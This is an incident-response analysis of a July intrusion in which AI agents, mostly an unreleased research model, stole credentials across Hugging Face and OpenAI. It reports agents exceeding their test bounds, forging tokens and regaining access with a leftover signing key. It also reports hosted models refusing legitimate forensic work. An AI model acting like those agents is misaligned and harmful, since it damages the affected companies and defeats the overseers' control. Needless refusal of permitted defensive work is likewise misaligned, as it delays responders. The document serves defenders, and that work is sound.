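To revoke the right credentials, the responders had to work out which ones the agents had taken. They had a log of more than 17,000 events, too many to go through by hand, and the agents had encrypted much of what they stored. So Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the log.

Hugging Face first tried Claude Opus and Fable, models from the AI company Anthropic. According to Forlini, they refused a large part of the work, which Hugging Face had not expected. The analysis involved sending the models real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out.

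Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider can block a request. With GLM-5.2, it rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

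Besides saving time, the model helped Hugging Face find secrets that a simple search of the logs missed. According to noze, that search found only a quarter of the secrets eventually recovered from the logs. To find the rest, the team had to work out how the agents had encrypted their files, using a key that Hatagale says the agents had left in their own logs. Relying on the simple search would have left the responders with a badly incomplete list of credentials to revoke. The wider rotation might have covered the gap, but it was slower and had only just begun by 16 July.

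The refusals probably didn't delay the network cut, since the team retrieved the launchpad logs while stopping the intrusion. The refusals may well have delayed some of the revocations. The disclosure doesn't state how much time the team lost.

Hugging Face could have prepared for this. noze argues that an incident response plan should name a model to use when the usual one refuses, and that staff should test it beforehand. Hugging Face gives other companies much the same advice. Hatagale is more sympathetic, and points out that an attacker has unlimited time to persuade a model to break its rules, while a defender under attack has none. That's true, but it is also a good reason to choose and test a backup model before an attack.

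A company could instead try to arrange fewer restrictions with a model's provider in advance. This might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send an outsider logs containing stolen credentials, some possibly still valid, during the break-in. Hugging Face counts keeping the credentials in-house as a second benefit of GLM-5.2. It also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

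Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because its business is hosting open models and it has the hardware to run them. One reader of the disclosure asked in a comment what smaller organisations should do, and another replied that four small desktop machines were enough to run GLM-5.2 for this kind of work. That is only a comment, but it suggests that a fallback does not need a data centre.

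### Two investigations of one incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it could describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could not name their operator. It thought the agents ran on software made for security research, and guessed that their model was either a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions. In fact, most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model running in a test without the usual safeguards.

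OpenAI first enquired as a customer, and that enquiry did not reveal the link between the company and the agent. OpenAI's report dates the enquiry to 17 July, but Willison's notes on the company's conference talk date it to 16 July.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already rotated two of them. Credentials are unique, so the two companies were probably dealing with the same thief. OpenAI's package server and the outside account also matched, which left little doubt.

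OpenAI's responders were holding another company's credentials, so they would have had a reason to call even if Hugging Face had kept the intrusion secret. The call would have been less useful if Hugging Face had not recorded which credentials it had replaced and why.

OpenAI's report confirms that two of the credentials it reported to Hugging Face had already stopped working, but doesn't give the total. Willison's notes suggest that all of them had. If there were others, Hugging Face may have first learned of them from OpenAI, a week after it cut the agents off. The wider rotation would have disabled those too, if it had covered them by then.

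## How much time do defenders have?

The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered came 57 hours and 36 minutes after its production systems first leaked credentials. A faster response would have saved some of what the agents took, but it's hard to say how fast it needed to be, because agents don't gain access at a steady rate. In the cases with published timestamps, defenders sometimes had most of a day before the next serious gain in access and sometimes less than a minute.

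### The parts of the delay

The time a response takes is a sum:

**response time = detection + triage + decision + execution + spread**

Detection lasts from the agent's action until an alert reaches the defenders. Triage is finding out whether the alert is real and what it concerns. The decision is complete when someone with the authority to act chooses a measure. Execution is carrying out that measure, and spread is the time until it works everywhere, for example until every server stops accepting a revoked token.

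A response prevents a gain only if this total is shorter than the time the agent needs to make the gain, with both times measured from the same action by the agent. Measuring from the alert leaves out detection, which can take up nearly all of the delay. Detection took about 98% of the time between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and OpenAI's first move to stop the runs on 19 July. But the agents read 956 secrets and gained root on a host machine during the remaining 2%, so a short part of the delay can still matter.

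The sum may also be infinite, because responders may never decide to stop the run. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and a fairly good explanation of it, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Automation can shorten detection, triage and execution. Software can read every log entry as it arrives, a language model can sort the alerts, and a prepared script can suspend a hundred accounts almost as quickly as one. Automation shortens the decision only if somebody has decided beforehand which measures may go ahead without approval. It does little to shorten spread, which depends on how the company built its systems. If a server checks only once an hour whether a token is still valid, it can keep accepting a revoked token for up to an hour, however fast the script runs.

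Speeding up one part of the response may not be enough. In the invented chain of four steps, the response took 20 minutes, including 10 for a person to read the alert and decide. If a language model cut those 10 minutes to one, the response would still take 11 minutes, and the agent would have created its administrator account after nine minutes.

### What a faster response on 11 July would have saved

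OpenAI's timestamps allow this calculation for a real incident. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face worker first returned production credentials to an agent. The agents shared the credentials on their message board after 26 minutes. They ran their first command on a worker after 11 hours 29 minutes, took the VPN key after 15 hours 40 minutes, and had a forged token working after 29 hours 12 minutes. They first used the VPN key after 42 hours 21 minutes, and downloaded the source code less than two hours later.

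Suppose Hugging Face had completed its response by one of four deadlines, counted from 04:38. In a complete response, responders would have removed everything the agents had gained by then and closed the routes they were using or about to use.

| Response complete after | What the agents had gained by then | What the response would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Credentials from one worker's settings | Sharing the credentials, and everything later |
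| 30 minutes | The same credentials, on the message board for four minutes | Nearly all use of the shared credentials, and everything later |
| 4 hours | Probably little more | Commands on workers, and everything later |
| 24 hours | Commands on many workers, root on a machine, the VPN key and administrator's rights over at least one cluster | The working forged token, use of the VPN key and the copying of source code |

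Responding within four hours would have been almost as good as responding within ten minutes. OpenAI's list of key events has no entries between 05:04 and 15:04 that day. The list is incomplete, and at some point after the agents shared the credentials, one of them used a shared token to obtain keys to cloud storage. OpenAI doesn't give a time for that, so it may have happened during that gap. But the big losses came after the first command on a worker at 16:07. OpenAI reports that the agents then took under 13 hours to gain administrator rights and control of whole machines across several clusters.

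The table overstates how much speed would have helped, because its results depend heavily on the response being "complete". The agents ran their first command through a different flaw from the one that had leaked the credentials, and they probably didn't need those credentials. Even if Hugging Face had revoked the credentials and fixed the flaw that leaked them by 05:08, the agents might well have been running commands at 16:07. To prevent that, responders would probably have had to suspend the processing of uploaded datasets early on a Saturday, based on one strange file.

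As in the invented chain, a late response also takes more work. After 24 hours, Hugging Face would have had to rebuild machines and replace the VPN key and the shared credential for the clusters, among much else, so slow detection makes the response take longer to carry out.

A late response can still help a lot, though. The agents held the VPN key for 26 hours and 41 minutes before they used it. If Hugging Face had replaced the key during that time, the theft would have done no harm, and the agents would have found it harder to reach the source code, which the company's network restrictions protected from outsiders.

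### Six minutes in May

Sysdig, which sells attack-detection software, has described an intrusion that left defenders far less time. The intruder got in on 10 May 2026 through a publicly known flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. The times below come from *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), and the last column shows how much time remained before data was last copied from the victim's database.

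| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the Marimo server | 1 h 8 min 39 s |
| 18:24:14 | Began collecting credentials | 1 h 8 min 9 s |
| 19:26:31 | First used a stolen cloud key | 5 min 52 s |
| 19:26:52 | Read a stored login key for another server | 5 min 31 s |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to that server | 1 min 53 s |
| 19:32:23 | Made the last copy from an internal database | None |

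Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, but the timestamps add up to nearly 69 minutes. About 62 of those passed between the start of the credential theft and the first use of a stolen key. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the stolen values from one set of tools to another.

The time available depended heavily on what set off the alarm. A company that noticed the theft would have had about an hour to stop this chain by revoking the two cloud credentials. A company that noticed only when somebody used one of them would have had less than six minutes for all five parts of the response.

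Clark infers that an AI agent was choosing the commands in the later stages. Those commands included a planning note in Chinese and a request for a database table whose name the intruder seems to have guessed, and they formatted their output for another program to read. Together, this indirect evidence is fairly convincing. The speed is weaker evidence, because an ordinary script can be just as fast. But a script has to be written for a known target, and this intruder found its way around an unfamiliar database in two minutes.

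Sysdig's other case, Jadepuffer, is an extortion attack. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that an agent entered a server running Langflow, software for building AI applications, and used it to attack a production database server elsewhere. There it tried to give itself an administrator account on a service that stores settings for other programs. The first login failed. The agent issued a correction 31 seconds later, and its next login worked, 54 seconds after the first attempt to create the account.

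The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration items with a key that it never saved, so paying the ransom would not have recovered them. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel argues that a person, apparently an unskilled one, still directed the model. That's a reasonable objection to calling the attack fully autonomous, but it doesn't change the 31-second figure. Clark doesn't give the attack's total duration, so the case is better evidence of how fast an agent recovers from an error than of how long a company would have to stop the agent.

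OpenAI's new targets look long compared with these times. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and staff then have 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert, so an hour can pass before execution starts. An hour would have been soon enough to protect the 956 secrets on 19 July, but in the Marimo case, an hour from the first use of a stolen cloud key would have been about ten times too long.

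### Breakout time and dwell time

Security companies publish two figures useful for comparison. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their lateral movement to another system. Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone detects them.

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one of the company's cases, the intruder began taking data within four minutes of getting in.

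Global median dwell time, by contrast, rose to 14 days in 2025 from 11 in the previous period, according to Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean operations that place IT workers inside companies.

These figures suggest that many intruders reach a second machine within the first hour and then go unnoticed for days. One can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other, because they come from different companies and intrusions, and one is an average while the other is a median. But they suggest that many organisations have more to gain from noticing intruders sooner than from reacting faster afterwards.

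A third figure concerns criminal groups that specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which might install ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud's explanation is that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in itself, so AI may not be the cause. Either way, a minor alert that used to leave defenders most of a working day to respond may now leave them almost no time.

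All these figures need some caution because they come from companies that sell protection against fast intruders, and each company counts only the intrusions it sees. Mandiant's data come from more than 500,000 hours of its own incident response work, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), so they describe organisations with a problem serious enough to call in specialists. Breakout times exclude intruders who were stopped on the first machine, and dwell times exclude those nobody has found yet. The figures cover 2025, and none separates agents from people.

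By these measures, the July agents were not especially fast. They had commands running on several Hugging Face workers within 1 hour 51 minutes of the first command, almost four times CrowdStrike's average breakout time. This was probably because they had to find the flaws themselves, while the Marimo intruder used one that was already public. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect the activity that began on 8 July, close to Mandiant's median for ordinary intruders.

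### A hard network with nobody watching

The newest evidence about agents' pace comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper reports on three OpenAI models that tried to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the models to find, and its security controls were stronger.

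The test took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

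If a company had detected even the fastest run at its start and finished responding within four hours, it would have stopped the agent before it reached its goal. But the agent might still have gained a lot of access by then, and defenders can't tell from the total attack time when it would have passed each barrier.

At these prices, a dozen attempts would cost around $2,000, so an attacker could run them all at once and lose little if defenders stopped most of them.

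But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had automated security controls and no team watching and responding, so the result is not evidence that the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials but in effect began with a foothold.

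An active security team could make these times longer or shorter. The AI Security Institute has noted that these simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, lack penalties for setting off alerts, so an agent has no reason to be quiet. One that had to be careful would probably need longer, which would give defenders more time if they noticed it at all. But the test didn't reward speed either, so an agent might be able to finish in less than 15.4 hours.

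Better barriers can probably still give defenders more time. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite.

A model that fails the institute's test can also be dangerous when it works with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July intrusion, alongside the research model that carried out most of it. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and another read protected data with a credential it found on the message board. An agent that can't complete a chain alone may need to complete only one step if other agents have already posted the rest.

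### Signals that come early

Good signals come from actions that an intruder must take and ordinary software seldom takes. They differ in how early they appear and how strongly they indicate an intrusion.

Unusual identity calls, which are requests to the service that manages accounts and permissions, come early in an intrusion. An intruder with a stolen key often has to ask which account the key belongs to, because it doesn't know what the key gives access to. This was the first thing the Marimo intruder did with a stolen cloud key. The alert that OpenAI received on 19 July was also for unusual identity calls. But many legitimate tools make identity calls every day, so a single call is weak evidence of an intrusion.

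An agent may also have requests refused before it gains more privileges. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a Hugging Face worker's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read the cluster's stored secrets, but the cluster denied the request. A program that handles datasets has little need to read those secrets, so even a refused request warranted an alert.

Reading many secrets is stronger evidence, because most programs need only a few. By the time an alert arrives, the intruder has the secrets but still has to use them, and it took more than a day to use the VPN key. But the Marimo intruder requested secrets 12 times in 22 seconds from 11 internet addresses, and Clark notes that this defeats an alarm that looks at each address separately. An alarm that counted requests by credential would probably have caught the intruder, and a single key in use from so many places at once is suspicious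 in itself.

A new administrator account is even stronger evidence, but it appears late, because an intruder normally needs elevated privileges to create one. Checking for new accounts would still have helped OpenAI. Agents created two on 26 June, and responders didn't find signs of them for almost nine days. Comparing the server's administrators with an approved list every day would have revealed both accounts within a day.

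Clark recommends watching for attackers' goals, such as reading credentials or becoming an administrator, and relying less on known sequences of commands. A human group tends to reuse its scripts, which leave the same traces at every victim. An agent writes new commands for each target, but it still has to get credentials.

The obvious remedy for weak signals is to combine them. Suppose that machine accounts log in to a company's systems 100,000 times a day, and that one of those logins belongs to an agent. If a warning sign appears in 1% of legitimate logins, an alert for that sign produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and nobody will read them all. If the company requires three such signs in the same login, and the signs are independent, the expected number is:

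100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 false alarms a day

One false alarm every ten days is manageable, but in practice the signs aren't independent. A maintenance job that renews passwords also makes identity calls, reads many secrets and may create accounts. If one login in a thousand belongs to a job like that, the company is back to 100 false alarms a day.

Signs of the agent may also never appear together in a single login. In July, they were scattered across dozens of workers, several kinds of credential and the records of different services. To combine them, the software has to work out that they belong to the same intruder, which was a large part of the work investigators spent days on afterwards. Hugging Face's software connected several weak signals, but this didn't help until a person acted on the result.

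Combining signals takes time as well. An alarm that requires three signs can't go off until the agent has produced the third, and by then the agent may have reached its goal. In the Marimo case, the first use of a stolen cloud key and the first read of a login key were 21 seconds apart. The next major step, the login to another server, came more than three and a half minutes later. A rule that also required the login would have left defenders less than two minutes to respond.

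### Fake credentials

A fake credential avoids much of this problem. The defender creates a key or password that looks real but gives access to nothing, leaves it where an intruder would look, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. No legitimate program has a reason to use it, so a single attempt is strong evidence of an intrusion, even if the defender doesn't know how the intruder got in. In the invented chain, the company could put a fake administrator's key next to the conversion software's token on machine A. An agent that tried the fake key would set off the alarm before it reached the real key on machine B.

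Agents seem likely to fall for fake credentials, because they test the credentials they find. The agent that found the 14 Hugging Face user tokens checked that the accounts had permission to upload before it shared them. Agents also checked stolen cloud storage keys and tokens for Hugging Face's messaging platform. If any of these had been fake, checking it would have set off the alarm. The message board might also have helped the defenders, because other agents would probably have tried the fake credential too.

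The Jadepuffer case is more direct evidence that an agent can take bait repeatedly. The agent downloaded a file of credentials from the Langflow server and saved it "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it. This wording suggests that the server was a decoy, though Clark doesn't call it one. Clark also reports that the agent read text planted on the target and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart.

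These few cases don't establish a success rate, though. An agent capable enough to find unknown flaws may also suspect a key that is too easy to find. If agents share messages, one suspicious agent could warn the others. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems but has not reported how well they work.

A fake credential also triggers no alert until somebody uses it. A fake cloud key on the Marimo server might have gone unused for an hour after the intruder copied it, and a fake VPN key at Hugging Face might have given no warning for more than a day. Planting several kinds therefore makes sense, as does watching for reads of the files that contain them. When one triggers an alert, defenders can skip most of triage, but they still have to choose a response, carry it out and wait for the change to reach every system.

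## Why can an agent keep its access after its credentials are revoked?

Revoking a credential shuts an agent out only if every system that accepts the credential gets the update and the agent can't obtain another with the same access. Both conditions often fail. Some tokens keep working for an hour or more after an administrator revokes them, because the servers that accept them never check with the system that issued them. An agent that holds a signing key, or can still run commands on a machine that can obtain new credentials, can replace a revoked one within seconds.

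### What survives a revocation

The table below covers the main kinds of credential. Two of them come from OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program gets an access token, which it presents to the services it uses, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

| Credential | How a company revokes it | What can survive |
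|---|---|---|
| Password | Changes it or disables the account | Sessions and tokens from earlier logins |
| API key (a long random string that a program uses like a password) | Deletes it | Sessions that the intruder opened with it |
| OAuth refresh token | Cancels it with the issuer | Access tokens that the intruder already obtained with it |
| Self-contained access token | Usually has to let it expire | The token itself, until then |
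| Temporary cloud credential | Refuses sessions that began before a given time | Later sessions, and any long-term key |
| Kubernetes service-account token | Deletes the account or the program it belongs to | Any right to request another token |
| Certificate | Puts it on a list of revoked certificates | Access to systems that don't read the list |
| Signing key | Replaces it and stops accepting the old one | Accounts that the intruder created with forged tokens |

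Even passwords and API keys, which a server checks against a stored record, can keep working after that record is deleted, because large services keep copies of it in many places and the copies take time to update. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* describes a test by Aikido Security in which deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes. The median over ten trials was about 16 minutes, according to daily.dev, although Google's console describes the deletion as immediate. The Marimo intruder needed far less time, six minutes, to go from first using a stolen cloud key to finishing with the database.

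Google's keys for service accounts, the identities that programs use, stopped working about five seconds after they were deleted, so a long delay isn't inevitable. Google declined to change the slower keys and called the delay a known property of the system. During the delay, it is also hard for responders to tell which stolen key an agent is trying, because Google's traffic graph puts every attempt with a deleted key under one "unknown" label.

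A session opened with an API key can also outlast the key. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes intruders who used a stolen Amazon Web Services (AWS) key to open a separate login session, which kept its access after responders deactivated the key. CrowdStrike advises attaching a deny-all rule to the compromised user, and warns that containment may be impossible if the stolen key belongs to the account's root user.

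Kubernetes gives programs in a cluster their own service accounts and signed tokens. The cluster's control server refuses a token once the account or program it belongs to is deleted, but a system outside the cluster that checks only the signature will accept it until it expires. At Hugging Face, the larger problem was that the agents could get more tokens. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* notes that they obtained service-account tokens through Kubernetes' normal request function and had a role that let them start programs anywhere in the cluster. Deleting one program and its token would have done little to reduce their access.

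Certificates often last for months. Their issuer can publish a list of revoked certificates, but the list only works on systems that check it, and Kubernetes doesn't check one for the certificates people use to log in to a cluster. The company can instead remove permissions from the name on the certificate or replace the authority that signed it, which also invalidates everyone else's certificates.

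### Why a signed token works until it expires

Many access tokens are self-contained. The usual format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. It consists of a short text, which gives the token's owner, permissions and expiry time, and a signature that the issuer makes with its signing key. Each server that accepts the tokens has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The server accepts a token if:

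- the signature matches the text
- the expiry time hasn't passed
- the permissions cover the request.

The server's check doesn't take into account changes made after the issuer signs the token. The server will accept the token until it expires, even if an administrator disables the account, changes its password and marks the token as revoked in the issuer's records. If the administrator revokes a 60-minute token after 10 minutes, it will work for another 50.

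The design means the server doesn't have to contact the issuer for every request and can keep working when the issuer is down. But it also means that revoking access may do less than responders expect. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, issues tokens of this kind. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by a security company, points out that disabling an account and revoking its sessions cancels only the refresh tokens. Most access tokens that an intruder already holds can last for up to 90 more minutes.

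Cancelling the refresh tokens is still worthwhile. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024) lists their lifetime as 14 days or more, so cancelling one can shorten access from two weeks to an hour and a half.

The OAuth standard for revoking tokens doesn't solve this problem. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that a program can send to the issuer to cancel a token. Issuers must support it for refresh tokens but are only advised to support it for access tokens. The request is mainly for cancelling tokens when someone logs out or uninstalls a program, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that the standard isn't meant as a defence against stolen tokens. The request also has to come from the program that was issued the token, which is awkward for responders dealing with hundreds of programs.

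*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a newer draft proposal, would let a security tool send an issuer a single request to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. This is closer to what responders need because they wouldn't have to know which tokens existed. But servers that check only signatures would still accept the self-contained tokens, so something has to notify those servers of the revocation.

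### Checking back with the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a request that a server can send to a token's issuer to check whether the token is still active. A server that does this stops accepting a revoked token at its next check.

Asking about every request is slow, so servers often store the answer for a while, and a revoked token can keep working until they ask again. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems can store nothing and accept the extra traffic. ERNW reports that Entra ID doesn't offer introspection because Microsoft considers checking every request too resource-intensive. The extra check seems well worth making for a server that hands out passwords and keys, though skipping it is understandable for email.

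The issuer can also tell the servers. In continuous access evaluation, the issuer sends a message to each participating server when something important happens to an account. This is the idea behind the Shared Signals Framework of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, and Microsoft bases its version on one part of that framework. Microsoft lists five events that trigger a message:

- an administrator deletes or disables the account
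- somebody changes or resets its password
- somebody turns on multifactor authentication for it
- an administrator revokes all its refresh tokens
- Microsoft's software rates the user as high risk.

Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW tested four services, measuring each combination of service and event three times. SharePoint and Teams usually refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, through which programs access many other Microsoft services, varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three measurements are too few for precise estimates, but they show that even an explicit revocation by an administrator can take minutes to take effect.

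The bigger weakness is that few services support the system. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and other resources, and only 33 of them supported it. Two services that would be useful to an agent trying to extend its access showed no sign of support: Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys, and Azure Resource Manager, through which administrators create and change cloud machines.

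An intruder may also be able to opt out, because the program that requests a token chooses whether the token will respond to these messages. An agent with a stolen refresh token can therefore request an ordinary token instead. Tokens that do respond can be more dangerous if no message arrives, because Microsoft allows them to last up to 28 hours. ERNW found that only 7 of the 33 lasted longer than usual, and that a setting for how often users must sign in returns them to the usual 60 to 90 minutes.

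Responders should therefore choose an action that triggers a message. Microsoft says that removing an account from an administrators' group can take up to a day to reach every service, and recommends revoking the user's sessions as well. All five events concern user accounts, but many of the credentials that agents stole in July belonged to machines and programs.

Other services are adding support. Wong (2025) announced it for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building source code, where access could previously last up to an hour after an administrator disabled the account.

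### Refusing sessions that began too early

AWS gives a program temporary credentials when the program takes on a role, a named set of permissions. The credentials last for an hour by default and can last up to 12, according to AWS. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says they cannot be revoked before they expire. But AWS checks their permissions at every request, so an administrator can still remove all of those permissions while the credentials are valid.

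AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains a button that does this for a whole role. It adds a rule:

**deny every action if the session began before the cut-off time**

AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect. AWS sets the cut-off for revoked sessions about 30 seconds in the future, in case someone renews a session while the rule is still spreading.

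The rule doesn't affect long-term keys or sessions that begin after the cut-off. The gap for new sessions matters a lot if the agent is still on a machine that can request them. OpenAI reports that at Hugging Face, the agents' control program collected a machine's temporary credentials whenever it started on a new worker. If Hugging Face had refused old sessions while the agents could still run commands on the worker, the agents could have collected new credentials a minute later.

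The rule also interrupts everyone else who uses the role, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. A company can instead deny a single session by name, but the name may change when a program uses one role to take on another. AWS lets companies label a session with a source identity that stays the same from role to role. Responders can use the label only if it was set before the intrusion.

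An explicit denial is safer than deleting the role's permissions, because a storage area can have its own rule that grants the role access. An agent could keep using that access after the role's other permissions were deleted.

### Credentials as a graph

Unlike a list of stolen credentials, a directed graph shows which of them would let the agent back in, if each point stands for a credential or a foothold and each arrow means "can be used to obtain".

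Let *H* be the set of things the agent holds, and let *R(H)* be everything it can reach from *H* by following arrows, including *H* itself. If the company takes away a set *X*, the agent still holds *H* − *X* and can soon obtain everything in *R(H − X)*. If *R(H − X)* includes an administrator's token, the agent can become an administrator again, however many such tokens the company has just revoked.

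Here is a new version of the invented company. Machine A still converts files and machine B still stores them, but this time B also holds the signing key for all of the company's tokens. The graph has seven points and eight arrows:

- commands on A → storage token
- storage token → commands on B
- commands on B → signing key
- signing key → storage token
- signing key → administrator's token
- administrator's token → administrator's account
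- administrator's account → administrator's token
- administrator's token → database password

The agent has worked through the graph and holds all seven. The staff notice an unfamiliar administrator account. What happens if they delete it, or try something more thorough?

| What the staff do | What the agent still holds | What it can get back |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the account | The other six | The account, with its administrator's token |
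| Delete the account and revoke every token | Commands on A and B, the signing key and the database password | Everything, starting with a forged administrator's token |
| Replace the signing key, which also invalidates every token | Commands on A and B, the account and the database password | Everything, because it can read the new key on B |
| Shut the agent out of A and B, replace the key, delete the account and change the database password | Nothing that works | Nothing |

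An agent that still has a signing key can make itself an administrator again in one step, even after staff have removed every administrator account and token it had. The key doesn't appear on the list of administrators, so checking that list won't reveal it. OpenAI's agents used a leftover signing key to return on 19 July. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep any program running on the server, because they could make new administrator tokens.

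The third attempt fails because the staff, who correctly identify the signing key as the problem, put its replacement on a machine that the agent still controls.

Some credentials matter far more than others. At Hugging Face, one shared credential led the agents to a list of about 54 clusters, although they didn't gain control of all of them. According to trackr.live, they became administrators of two clusters within one second. A responder who revoked credentials in the order the agents had stolen them could easily have spent an hour on tokens that gave no further access while the shared credential still worked.

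The graph simplifies by treating each arrow as needing only one thing, but the agents on 19 July needed both the encrypted signing key and the means to decrypt it. Needing both helps defenders, who can block the step by removing either one. A graph can also omit arrows that nobody knows about, such as one created by a forgotten key in a backup. An empty *R(H − X)* calculated from the graph therefore means only that the company has closed the routes it knows about.

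### The order of revocation

Responders can also use the graph to decide what to revoke first. If the agent holds something that lets it obtain a credential, revoking the credential first achieves little, because the agent can get another. Responders should therefore start by removing whatever gives the agent new credentials, then revoke the credentials it already has.

That rule isn't quite enough when the arrows form a loop. In the example, an administrator's token can create an account, and the account can log in to get a new token. If the staff delete the account first, the agent uses its token to create another, and if they revoke the token first, the agent logs in again. An agent can complete this loop faster than a person can click through two screens.

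Cloud systems make it harder to cut off an agent's access before it can respond. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* explains that changes to permissions in AWS take a few seconds to spread. During those seconds, an intruder with the right permissions could in theory notice the change and reverse it. A human would rarely be quick enough by hand, but a program could check constantly.

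The answer is to hold the loop still while breaking it. A reasonable order is:

1. **Freeze.** Cut the agent's access to the machines it controls, and block all administrative actions except from one machine known to be clean.
2. **Replace signing keys,** on machines that the agent can't read, and stop accepting the old ones.
3. **Remove everything that can obtain new tokens.** This includes the agent's accounts, refresh tokens and API keys, and permissions to issue tokens for other accounts.
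4. **Revoke the tokens and sessions that already exist,** including any that began during the first three steps.
5. **Change the other secrets that the agent could read,** such as database passwords.

If the company changes the database password while the agent still has an administrator's token, the agent could read the new password. The company can lift the freeze once it has finished the last step, rebuilt the machines, and fixed the flaws that let the agent in.

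Google Cloud gives similar advice for a compromised AI agent, though not as a strict sequence. It recommends deleting the running instance to remove the agent's identity, disabling compromised service accounts and their keys, and removing unneeded permissions to generate or sign tokens for accounts in other projects. Those permissions are easy to miss because they look harmless on their own, but they can let a service account that can't read anything important issue a token for one that can.

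When a company replaces a signing key in routine maintenance, it usually accepts the old and new keys together for a while so that existing tokens keep working. In an intrusion, that overlap would leave the stolen key valid. Servers may also store the old public key, and those that do will keep accepting forged tokens until they fetch the new one.

A company may have more than one secret this important. Agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July, and the 956 secrets agents read at OpenAI six days later included two other keys for the same server, its master key and join key. If someone revokes only the key the intruder has already used, another may still work.

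Staff sometimes have good reason to revoke tokens before replacing the key. If an agent is copying customer data with an access token, they should revoke the token immediately, even though the agent can get another, because forcing it to stop and renew may save some of the data. They shouldn't treat the intrusion as over, and they will have to revoke the agent's tokens again after replacing the key.

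### Why replacing everything is hard

A company could in principle avoid most of this analysis by replacing every credential it has, but most hesitate because replacing a credential breaks every program that still uses the old one.

Shared credentials, like the Artifactory login at OpenAI, are the hardest to revoke because staff have to find every program that uses the credential and give each one the replacement. Any program they miss stops working, perhaps at night and in a part of the business unrelated to the intrusion.

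Revoking access over a false alarm also disrupts work. Microsoft warns that if an administrator disables an account and quickly re-enables it, the account may take 15 minutes to start working in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange. That delay would annoy one employee, but it would cause an outage if the account ran an important service. Still, the disruption is limited and known in advance, which may not be true of the damage from leaving an agent with a working administrator's credential.

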